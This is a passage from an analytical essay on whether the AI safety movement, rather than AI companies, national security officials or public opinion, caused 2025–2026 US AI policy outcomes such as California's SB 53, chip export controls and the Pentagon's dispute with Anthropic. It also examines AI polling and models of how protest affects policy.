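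It is unclear whether Anthropic caused these changes, because other companies also wanted a lighter bill. SB 53 still covered contractors, for example, until the September amendments, more than a year after Anthropic's letter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says those amendments responded to opponents' concerns, and KQED linked to a Politico report of "apparent input from OpenAI, others". Removing contractors therefore counts as a success for Anthropic, which supported the bill, and for several organisations that didn't.

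Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though the bill lacked the liability rule it had wanted. In an August 2024 letter, the company had listed three elements it considered essential to any law on frontier AI. One was an incentive to make safety plans effective, because with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 allows fines for companies that break their own plans, but it creates no new liability for harm.

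A critic would say that Anthropic was happy to drop the expensive part, while a defender would say that it accepted the best bill on offer, much as the non-profit sponsors did when they kept supporting SB 53 after it lost its audits. Anthropic's original request for liability is weak evidence against a purely commercial motive, since a company that only wanted cheap regulation had no need to suggest it. But Anthropic offered liability as a replacement for pre-harm enforcement, and a company that believes it has the best safety plan in the industry might expect such a rule to hurt its rivals more.

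### The bills of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315 through its passage in May 2026, and the bill included the annual outside audits that California had removed. Those audits should have made a company less keen if its support depended only on cheap compliance. Anthropic's August 2024 letter had already named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. Its support for SB 315 fits a company acting on beliefs it already held, but it also fits one that already pays outsiders to test its models and wants its competitors to do the same.

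OpenAI's case is more revealing, because its position changed and its stated reason hardly did. It said it objected to SB 1047 because it wanted federal rules, and it backed SB 315 as a step towards a national standard. By then California and New York had both legislated, so OpenAI could no longer avoid state regulation altogether, and similar rules in a third state would cost it less than different ones. This is roughly what we would expect from a company adapting to laws it can't stop. If so, whoever got the first two laws passed, which may include the movement, is partly responsible for OpenAI's support for SB 315, and we shouldn't treat that support as an independent cause.

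According to press reports in 2026, both companies backed two more California bills. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified companies some protection in court if their models caused harm. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. The legal protection in SB 813 gives developers an obvious commercial reason to support it, so support for that version is poor evidence that they were persuaded or acted from conviction. AB 1405 mostly regulates auditors, so developers give up little by endorsing it.

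A researcher who counts these bills as shared victories or defeats should also record when each company took its position and on which version of the bill. Within nine months, SB 53 went from a whistleblower bill to a broad transparency bill to a narrower one, and Anthropic endorsed only the last. Recording the company simply as a supporter of SB 53 would suggest that it backed outside audits in California in 2025, but it endorsed the bill three days after the audits were removed.

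### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company gets the government to regulate in its favour instead of the public's. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for the wave of state AI bills that was hurting startups.

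In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle published the best-known theory behind this kind of charge. In his example, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought them immoral, and bootleggers supported the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to conspire, or even to like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers benefited from it.

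The theory can apply to AI even if everyone at Anthropic sincerely fears a catastrophe. The movement would ask for a range of measures, some of which would hurt Anthropic, and the company would put its money, expertise and access behind the ones it could accept. Those measures would pass, the movement would defend the result as a safety law, and legislators would feel that they had dealt with the problem. SB 53 fits this account quite well, since the provisions that survived from SB 1047 mostly required what Anthropic already did.

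The claim about startups is weaker. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in his reply to Sacks. He had told KQED in September that "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold must still report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic information about their models, but very few startups can afford to train a model that large.

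The law more plausibly burdened Anthropic's large competitors. In August 2024 Anthropic complained that some companies still had no safety policy and that others were vague about theirs. A law that makes every company publish one is a greater burden on those companies than on Anthropic. This could also explain why trade associations representing large technology companies opposed a bill that was said to favour them, since a bootlegger can be a single firm. However, a law against dumping waste in rivers also costs polluters more than it costs a factory that already treats its waste, and hardly anyone would call that capture. To support the charge of capture, critics need to show that the law serves Anthropic at the public's expense.

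Researchers who study capture in AI policy tend to worry about the opposite danger from the one Sacks describes. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts feared mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that put some goals ahead of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. By their standard, the provisions dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53 are the suspicious part of the California story.

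The capture charge also weakens the claim that the movement is too powerful. If Anthropic picks which of the movement's ideas become law, then the company has the influence and the movement mostly supplies arguments. To argue that both are powerful, critics would have to show that the movement won something Anthropic didn't want, or that it determined what Anthropic wanted.

### Where the movement ends and the company begins

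Separating the movement's influence from the companies' assumes that we can tell the two apart. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed. Signing such letters is also something the movement does, so a researcher has to decide whether this one shows the movement influencing two companies from the inside or two companies agreeing with their own staff.

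She could sort people by employer, which would credit the letter entirely to the industry. This method is simple to apply but gives odd results. If a researcher at a non-profit moves to Anthropic and keeps making the same arguments to the same legislators, the movement's measured influence falls and the company's rises.

Alternatively, the researcher could sort people by their goals. Employees who press for rules against severe harm would then count as part of the movement wherever they work. But people's goals are hard to know, and it is unclear where to draw the line. If Anthropic's safety researchers belong to the movement, perhaps its policy staff do too, and then perhaps its chief executive. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 would then count as the movement endorsing its own bill, and the researcher's definition alone would have ruled out the company as a rival explanation for the movement's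 success.

Whether researchers count safety-minded employees at the companies as part of the movement can affect their estimate more than anything in the data. In the earlier example, the imaginary audit bill had a 70% chance of passing if the non-profits campaigned and a 60% chance if they didn't. Suppose the chance would have been only 35% if the employees had also done nothing, so that their employers stayed neutral. Researchers who agreed on all of this would put the movement's influence at 10 percentage points if they counted only the non-profits and 35 if they also counted the employees.

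The same difficulty arises with other groups at the edges of the movement. The Assembly committee listed 56 registered supporters of SB 53, with Encode appearing under three names. Some, like the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory, clearly belong to the movement. Others are labour unions, parents' groups and privacy campaigners, which may care little about catastrophic risk. Elicit, an AI company that also supported the bill, is harder to place. Critics can make the movement look powerful by counting all 56, while defenders can make it look small by counting only the groups that work solely on catastrophic risk.

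People also have an incentive to change who counts as part of the movement to suit the occasion. A non-profit might include Anthropic's employees in its community when applying for a grant, then describe itself as a few underfunded volunteers when a journalist asks about its power. Researchers can avoid this by choosing their definitions before they look at which bills passed, and by reporting results for both a narrow definition and a wide one. If the movement seems influential only under the wide definition, most of that influence depends on people whose employers could tell them to stop.

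## National security officials as allies

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced computing chips and the machines that make them. Security officials had their own reasons for wanting these export controls. AI safety advocates have since defended the controls and asked for tighter ones, but the controls can't be credited to the movement just because it got what it wanted.

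### The rules of October 2022

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials justified restricting advanced chips by saying China was using them to build advanced weapons, speed up its military planning and commit human rights abuses. None of the officials mentioned the danger that people might lose control of an AI system.

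The order of events also suggests that the officials were behind the new rules. In July 2022 Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, told Congress that he was reviewing its controls on China. Around the same time the bureau began restricting particular companies' sales of AI chips. On September 16 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. At a briefing the next month, the bureau tied the new rules to his remarks, according to Arnold & Porter's *US government expands export controls* (2022).

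In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for tighter chip controls (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). The existing controls were almost two and a half years old by then, so the request can't have caused them, although it might have helped to keep them in place.

The movement could still have influenced the rules earlier. To show that it did, a researcher would need evidence from before July 2022, such as a memo by a safety-minded analyst that proposed these limits and reached Estevez's or Sullivan's staff. The official announcement wouldn't help much, because the bureau uses its powers for national security and foreign policy reasons, and an official who privately worried about runaway AI would still have written about China's military.

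### Attempts to tighten the controls

By 2025 the argument was over whether to loosen or tighten the controls. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before any went to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it with White House backing, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to beat him.

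In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. The Biden administration had refused such licences by default. From January 2026 the Trump administration judged them case by case. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes the conditions: testers in the United States had to check the chips first, sales to China couldn't exceed half of domestic sales, and the Treasury took 25%. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization".

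Many in Congress agreed with Pottinger. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 that January for the AI Overwatch Act, even though David Sacks publicly opposed it from the White House (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). By November the Senate had added the act and two other bills to its version of the next defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Main backers in Congress | Opponents | Position in early December 2026 |
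|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Banks, with support in both parties | Nvidia, the White House | Dropped in 2025 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and let Congress block licences | Banks, Elizabeth Warren, Brian Mast | Sacks, trade groups | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make exporters track where advanced chips go | Bill Foster, Bill Huizenga | Nvidia and other companies, which doubted that tracking would work | Cleared for the final defence bill |
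| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment | Pete Ricketts | Trade groups | Cleared, after negotiators softened its limits on servicing machines |

Eastland says the Overwatch ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The White House had added provisions to the Overwatch bill and given technical advice on the Match Act without endorsing either, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

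The three surviving bills advanced in large part because of a scandal. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence had identified a businesswoman close to Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former company was already under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. Two weeks later House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favoured limits and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3 the last lawmaker who had to approve the bills agreed to include them in the final defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

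Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for all three bills on November 30 (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). By then, the Senate's version already included them and the Speaker had come to support them. If Anthropic influenced these bills, it probably did so through earlier lobbying.

### What the defeats show

The H200 decision was the kind of challenge that Dowding says separates power from luck. The movement had strict chip controls as long as the White House wanted them, but it couldn't stop a new president who wanted to sell chips. This suggests the movement owed its earlier success on chips largely to the government's agreement.

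But the China hawks, including the Foreign Affairs chairman and a former deputy national security adviser, lost along with the safety advocates, so we can't tell from the defeat which group mattered more. Their combined efforts weren't enough against Nvidia and the president, but they may have had some effect, since a campaign can raise a bill's chances from 20% to 40% and still lose.

The defeat also made less difference to China's chip supply than one might expect. None of the H200s that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Beijing had reportedly decided to allow purchases only in exceptional circumstances, which may be why H200s stayed out of China for several months, as campaigners had wanted.

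The progress of late 2026 is no easier to credit to the coalition, whose members wanted much the same thing in both years but lost in 2025 and were close to winning in 2026. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the hawks gained ground because their most effective opponent had become the best illustration of their case. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* notes that the Democrats had also just won both chambers of Congress, partly by opposing the AI industry. Neither change required the safety movement to become more persuasive.

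The coalition may still have been necessary, because without finished bills and willing sponsors the scandal might have produced only angry hearings. Knowing who wrote the bills would help test this. Sacks shared a post alleging that former Obama and Biden staffers were orchestrating the Overwatch Act, while Mast said his version drew partly on technical help from the Trump administration.

### Why agreement is hard to read

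People who support chip controls want them for different reasons. Mast told his committee that the issue was "the future of military warfare". Amodei thinks a lead over China would let American companies develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that controls would put America in a stronger negotiating position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. Wiblin and Mast will support the same bills unless China offers such a treaty in exchange for chips, which Wiblin might want to accept and Mast might not.

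Companies can have commercial reasons too. A Newsmax column, *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026), argued that keeping chips at home makes them cheaper for firms like Anthropic.

Officials also have information that advocates don't. In November 2026 the heads of the intelligence agencies discussed the concerns about Nvidia with senior lawmakers at a briefing on Iran.

A lawmaker who hardened her position that week may have been responding to something no campaigner had heard.

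Advocates can also back an official who already agrees with them. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that in February 2026 a political fund in the network that Anthropic finances announced ads praising Ricketts for supporting export controls. Ricketts already held that view, so the ads are not evidence that the movement changed his mind.

Advocates may also talk about China because officials listen when they do. In its March 2025 request, Anthropic said the United States had to act "to maintain technological leadership". *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic later said three Chinese companies had used its Claude models to improve their own, and linked this to its case for tighter limits. Amodei may well believe all this, but if advocates learned such language from officials, similar wording is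 evidence of the officials' influence on the advocates.

People also move between the two groups. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that by May 2025 Anthropic had hired two former Biden officials, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, and that a third, Ben Buchanan, was advising it. When Anthropic asks for chip controls, it may be repeating a view that its staff formed in government.

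### The Pentagon dispute

Researchers can learn little from issues on which the groups agree, so they should look for ones on which they disagree, such as military use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from doing business with it.

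The dispute also shows why internal documents matter. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation, officially made to protect national security, was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her evidence included an internal Pentagon memo that cited the company's dealings with the press as grounds for raising its risk level, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

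A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may have both feared this and wanted to punish the company. Officials who back chip controls could also have mixed motives, but nobody has sued to get the memos that might reveal them.

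Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed, and Anthropic has mostly lost so far. It kept its restrictions, but the Pentagon was free to remove Claude from its systems. This is some evidence that the company has little influence over defence officials when they want something different.

The dispute is weaker evidence about the movement, because Anthropic is one company and was quarreling over a contract with an administration that already disliked it. Albergotti had reported nine months earlier that White House staff resented Anthropic's lobbying and its hiring of Biden officials. The Pentagon's leaders also weren't the people pushing the chip bills. Lawmakers from both parties still met Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in March to discuss AI security, while the company was suing the government.

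In a separate dispute with Anthropic, Commerce officials ordered the company on June 12, 2026, to keep foreign nationals from using two of its newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone until the department relented on June 30. In Schneider's *Emergency Pod*, the host joked that the administration had "caught the AI safety bug", but he said the trigger was apparently a way around the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. A researcher who saw only the order might have attributed it to the AI safety movement's warnings.

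thezvi writes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who should supervise the most capable models. The claim that security officials supported a policy is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies which officials.

### Open weights and international limits

Developers sometimes publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anybody can run or modify it. A safety advocate who fears misuse has reason to oppose this for the most capable models. A security official might also oppose it, to keep those models from China, or might support it so that the rest of the world builds on American models instead of Chinese ones. Only in the second case do the official and the advocate disagree, which helps a researcher separate their influence.

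International limits on AI development divide the movement's allies. Amodei rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. If Congress rejected their ban, Anthropic and the China hawks would both get what they wanted, and campaigners for a ban would lose. Whether a researcher counted that as a defeat for the movement would depend on whether they had classified Anthropic as part of it.

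### Safety and security in the same documents

A researcher might try to separate the two camps by reading the policies themselves. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that makes this possible on a large scale, described in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They wrote a weighted checklist for each of five policy goals, including safety and national security. They cut 91 policy documents into overlapping 200-word passages and used a language model to measure how closely each passage matched each checklist item in meaning. A document's score on each item came from its best-matching passage.

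The 20 documents chosen as examples of safety policy matched the national security checklist slightly better than the safety checklist, with average scores of 54.7 and 53.3 out of 100.

Some of that overlap comes from the checklists, because both include cybersecurity. Most scores fell between 40 and 65, which Carvão and colleagues think may partly reflect how such language models represent text, so a gap of 1.4 points means little. The tool also measures which topics a document covers, not what the law would do about them, so a clause exempting military AI from testing could score much like one requiring that testing.

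Even a perfectly accurate measure of the topics in bills wouldn't reveal the motives behind them. If security content in safety bills rose over time, advocates might have borrowed security officials' language, officials might have rewritten the advocates' bills, or both might have reacted to the same cyberattack. A researcher would need dated drafts and the names of the people who changed them to choose between these explanations.

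## Public opinion as a rival cause and as a channel

By late 2026 about two thirds of Americans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. A legislator who voted for an AI safety law may only have been doing what her voters wanted, in which case the movement's letters and testimony made no difference to her vote. But the movement may also have changed what voters thought, how much they cared or what she knew about their views. Public opinion can therefore be a confounder, a mediator of the movement's influence, or both.

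Political scientists such as Martin Gilens, Benjamin Page and Peter Enns disagree about how much American policy follows the views of average voters, so public opinion may be a weaker rival cause than it appears.

### What Americans say they want

The most reliable polls recruit people at random instead of letting them volunteer. Two of these are the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, summarised in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, and NDTV Profit reports a result from NBC's exit poll at the November midterms.

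| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16 to July 19, 2026; 1,320 adults | Whether government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount to regulate" AI | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | September 24 to 28, 2026; 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8% |
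| ABC/Post/Ipsos, from The Pulse of NH | October 2026; adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Bad 57%, good 42% |
| NBC exit poll, from NDTV Profit | November 2026; midterm voters | Whether AI will harm society more than it helps | About two thirds said harm |

In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. So did 63% of the people who use AI most.

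None of these questions mentions a safety plan, an audit or an incident report. A legislator who only wanted to please the 68% could have restricted chatbots for children without regulating frontier developers. Public opinion is therefore a better explanation for why a state passed some AI law than for why the law requires annual outside audits. If the movement mostly influences the details of laws, polls like these can't rule out that influence.

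### How much voters care

Support for a rule is different from salience, which is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues. A legislator can safely ignore a large majority that supports a rule if those people will vote for her whatever she does about it.

In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as their most important issue, and 4% put it first or second, compared with 46% for the cost of living. In a House race with 300,000 voters, 1% is 3,000 people, who could decide a close race, but most House races aren't close.

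AI ranks far higher in importance on other questions. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. In exit polls reported by CBS News, AI data centres, the buildings full of computers that run the models, were a major factor for over half of midterm voters. The share of voters who care about AI therefore ranges from 1% to 77%, depending on the question.

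The main reason is that people can call any number of issues urgent but can put only one first. CBS News (2026) found that corruption and the cost of living were each a major factor for roughly nine in ten voters, which makes "over half" for data centres less impressive. NBC's exit poll had the opposite problem, because it asked voters to choose the country's most important issue from a list of six that didn't include AI (Adevărul, *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*, 2026).

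When salience is low, legislators have more freedom to listen to lobbyists, including the movement's, because few voters will punish them either way. High salience gives legislators a reason to act even if no advocate ever visits, so it weakens the movement's claims of influence more than low salience does, unless the movement itself raised it.

### Polls that advocates pay for

Interest groups often hire pollsters to help them persuade legislators. Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, give the example of Everytown for Gun Safety, which worked with a polling firm to survey Illinois voters about an assault weapons ban. A poll like this can be accurate and still be lobbying, because the group chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the results.

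The Alliance for American Manufacturing, a trade group, surveyed 1,800 registered voters in December 2025. In the headline result, 73% thought data centre projects should maximise job growth by using American-made materials (Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026)). Few people object to job growth, and the summary doesn't mention whether American materials cost more.

A poll question can also cover two issues at once. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". A voter who wants her job protected but has no view on AI regulation would probably call such a plan important.

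A pollster can also build an argument into an answer option. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen's collection of favourable polls, includes a January 2024 result from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because of the risks. That wording favours regulation unless the option for the other candidate gave an equally good reason.

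The choice of options matters even in polls with no obvious agenda. In early 2026 Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI and included the tech industry as an option. The tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. The polls also differ in their samples, dates and wording, but a lobbyist for federal preemption would quote Annenberg's result and a defender of state laws would quote Fox's. Neither pollster asked whether Congress should override existing state laws.

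Advocates' polls aren't always skewed, however. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a group that also publishes advice on political messaging, and its main result is very close to Annenberg's:

| | Navigator Research, October 2026: want more regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: government has done too little |
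|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 66% | 68% |
| Democrats | 74% | 80% |
| Independents | 56% | 61% |
| Republicans | 61% | 58% |
| Opposite view, everyone | 12% | 8% |

The surveys used different questions and were months apart, so comparing them is only a rough check. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that advocates created the majority for regulation through clever question wording.

Polls about a particular bill are easier to bias, because most people haven't heard of it and know only what the pollster tells them. Anthropic paid for a Massachusetts poll in which 75% supported a state safety bill. That result would be more informative if a second pollster repeated the question with the same description, but also gave half the sample an opponent's best argument. If support were only 50% in that half, a legislator should expect support to fall when the industry's ads begin.

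There is some evidence on how support holds up against trade-offs. Balara reports that most voters thought protecting the public should take priority over promoting innovation. But "innovation" is abstract, and voters might answer differently if they had to accept a year's delay to a medical tool that they or their parents need.

### Worries the movement didn't start

Americans dislike AI for many reasons, and the movement's main concern, severe harm from the most capable models, is only one of them. In Annenberg's surveys, 69% expected AI to be bad for privacy over the next ten years, 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs. Privacy and jobs also came out worst in an April poll of 1,001 voters, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. People can worry about losing their jobs to a chatbot without having heard an argument about AI takeover.

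Data centres are the clearest case. Neighbours complain that they are loud, lower property values, use too much water and raise electricity bills, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Fortune (2025) reported that many voters already objected to them in the November 2025 off-year elections. By August 2026, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from projects that their leaders had courted (Axios, *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, 2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* explains that candidates combined data centres, electricity rates and affordability into a single story.

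Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, within the margin of error, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell slightly. If general alarm about AI had been driving the opposition to data centres, we would expect all three to have risen, so the data centre backlash looks more like a separate development with its own causes.

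Local opposition to data centres may still help the movement. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres in their communities. Distrust of AI may cause this opposition or result from it. If it results from it, a homeowner who is angry about her electricity bill could end up supporting safety audits without the movement having done anything to persuade her.

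The movement is more likely to have influenced some of the other answers. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction, well below the shares for hacking (73%) and job losses (65%). That is still a lot of people for an idea that sounded eccentric not long ago, and years of campaigning probably contributed.

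Voters have also heard the movement's warning from the heads of AI companies, and long before that from Hollywood. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator* and said that "people relate to that" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). To credit the movement with shaping opinion, a researcher would need to show that people who encountered its message changed their minds more than similar people who didn't.

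### Telling legislators what their voters think

The movement could also work through public opinion without changing it. Serlin and You cite research showing that legislators often misjudge what their constituents want. They also cite a 2011 study by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson, in which legislators who received survey results from their own districts were more likely to vote in line with those results. If a senator changes her vote because an advocate showed her a poll of her district, the voters' opinion and the advocate's visit were both necessary for the change.

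Serlin and You's own research suggests why this is hard to see from voting records. They studied lobbying of Congress on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. They used hundreds of thousands of survey responses to estimate opinion in each district, and each group's public positions on bills to estimate its ideology. American law doesn't require groups to name the legislators they lobby, so Serlin and You inferred the targets from the campaign money that the groups' lobbyists gave to legislators.

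Conservative groups tended to lobby the representatives of conservative districts. When a district's opinion on an issue was one standard deviation further to the right, the groups lobbying its representative were about 0.1 standard deviations more conservative. Serlin and You also estimated how legislators would have voted without lobbying. They found that lobbying had small effects and, on average, brought votes slightly closer to what the district wanted.

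If AI safety advocates also mostly visit legislators whose voters already agree with them, many of the votes they win will be due to luck in Barry's sense. But AI may differ from the four issues in the study, because voters have had decades to form views on immigration and hardly any time to form views on model audits. Legislators may therefore know less about what their districts want, and could learn more from a poll.

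### Protest, allies and opinion

Researchers who study social movements have tried to work out whether movements matter once public opinion is taken into account. They have three main models:

- In the direct-effect model, protest changes policy by itself, whatever the public thinks.
- In the amplification model, protest makes legislators pay more attention to what the public already thinks.
- In the joint-effect model, protest works only in combination with political allies and favourable opinion.

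The sociologist Jon Agnone proposed the amplification model in his 2007 article *Amplifying Public Opinion*. He compared the number of pro-environmental laws Congress passed each year from 1960 to 1998 with the number of environmental protests and the level of public support for environmental protection. Protest and public support were each associated with more legislation, and the association with public support was stronger when there was more protest. Under this model, if a ten-point rise in public support produced one more law in a quiet year and two more in a year of heavy protest, the second law would have required both public support and protest.

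Marco Giugni's *Useless Protest?*, also from 2007, is less encouraging for activists. He used time-series data on the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995 to test whether protest affected policy directly, indirectly by first changing opinion or winning allies, or jointly with both. He found little evidence that protest had much effect on its own. The evidence for a joint effect was stronger, but the effect was still limited.

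We can write the joint-effect model with an interaction term, which multiplies the causes together instead of adding them. Let P be 1 if the movement campaigns and 0 if it doesn't, and define A for powerful allies and O for favourable opinion in the same way. With made-up numbers, a bill's chance of passing might be

chance = 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.15O + 0.30(P × A × O)

The last term is zero unless all three are present, so the campaign matters in only one of four situations:

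| Allies | Favourable opinion | Without campaign | With campaign | Effect of campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Yes | No | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| No | Yes | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 65% | 30 points |

If the four situations are equally common, a researcher who leaves out the interaction will find that campaigning adds 7.5 points on average, which is not its effect on any single bill.

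We also can't divide up the credit by adding the separate effects. In the last row, removing the campaign lowers the bill's chances by 30 points, removing the allies lowers them by 40, and removing public support lowers them by 45. These drops add up to 115 points, but the bill had only a 65% chance to begin with.

If this model is right, it undermines the common argument that the campaigners were superfluous because the public and several powerful companies already wanted an AI law. The campaign in the example works under exactly those conditions. Popular support makes it more likely that a bill would have passed anyway, but it can also make the campaign more effective. Nobody has good enough numbers for AI to tell which effect matters more.

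It will be a long time before anybody repeats Agnone's analysis for AI policy, because he had 39 years of federal legislation to work with, while states have been passing laws on frontier AI only since 2025. The protesters in his study also belonged to the movement he was studying, whereas the biggest crowds in AI policy have turned out against data centres. So if protest is amplifying public opinion about AI, much of that protest is probably not the safety movement's.

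### Fifty issues in five countries

Flöthe (2019), in *Speaking for the People?*, asked what kind of information helps lobbyists win. She used 50 proposals for policy change in Germany, Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, such as raising the retirement age and cutting coal subsidies. The researchers used newspapers, interviews with civil servants and official records to find 1,410 groups, firms and experts that had been active on these proposals. They surveyed them, and 380 answered the questions Flöthe needed, covering 46 of the proposals.

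Each respondent rated its own influence on the decision from 1 to 11 and reported, on five-point scales, how often it had used particular arguments. Flöthe counted arguments about evidence, feasibility, economic impact and existing law as expert information, and those about public support, fairness and morality as information on public preferences.

A one-point increase in a group's use of expert information was associated with about one point more perceived influence, while the same increase in its use of information about public preferences was associated with 0.43 points less. Flöthe found a similar pattern when comparing what the groups wanted with what the governments did. Groups that relied mainly on expert information had a predicted 73% chance of getting their way, compared with 40% for those that relied mainly on information about public preferences.

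She doesn't think that telling a minister about public opinion does any harm. Weaker groups may turn to popularity because they have no expertise to offer, and the negative result appeared only after she controlled for media attention or expert information. Controlling for media attention could be a mistake if it is a mediator, meaning that groups gain influence by getting their popular support into the newspapers. But when she left media attention out, the result for expert information stayed the same and the negative one fell just short of statistical significance.

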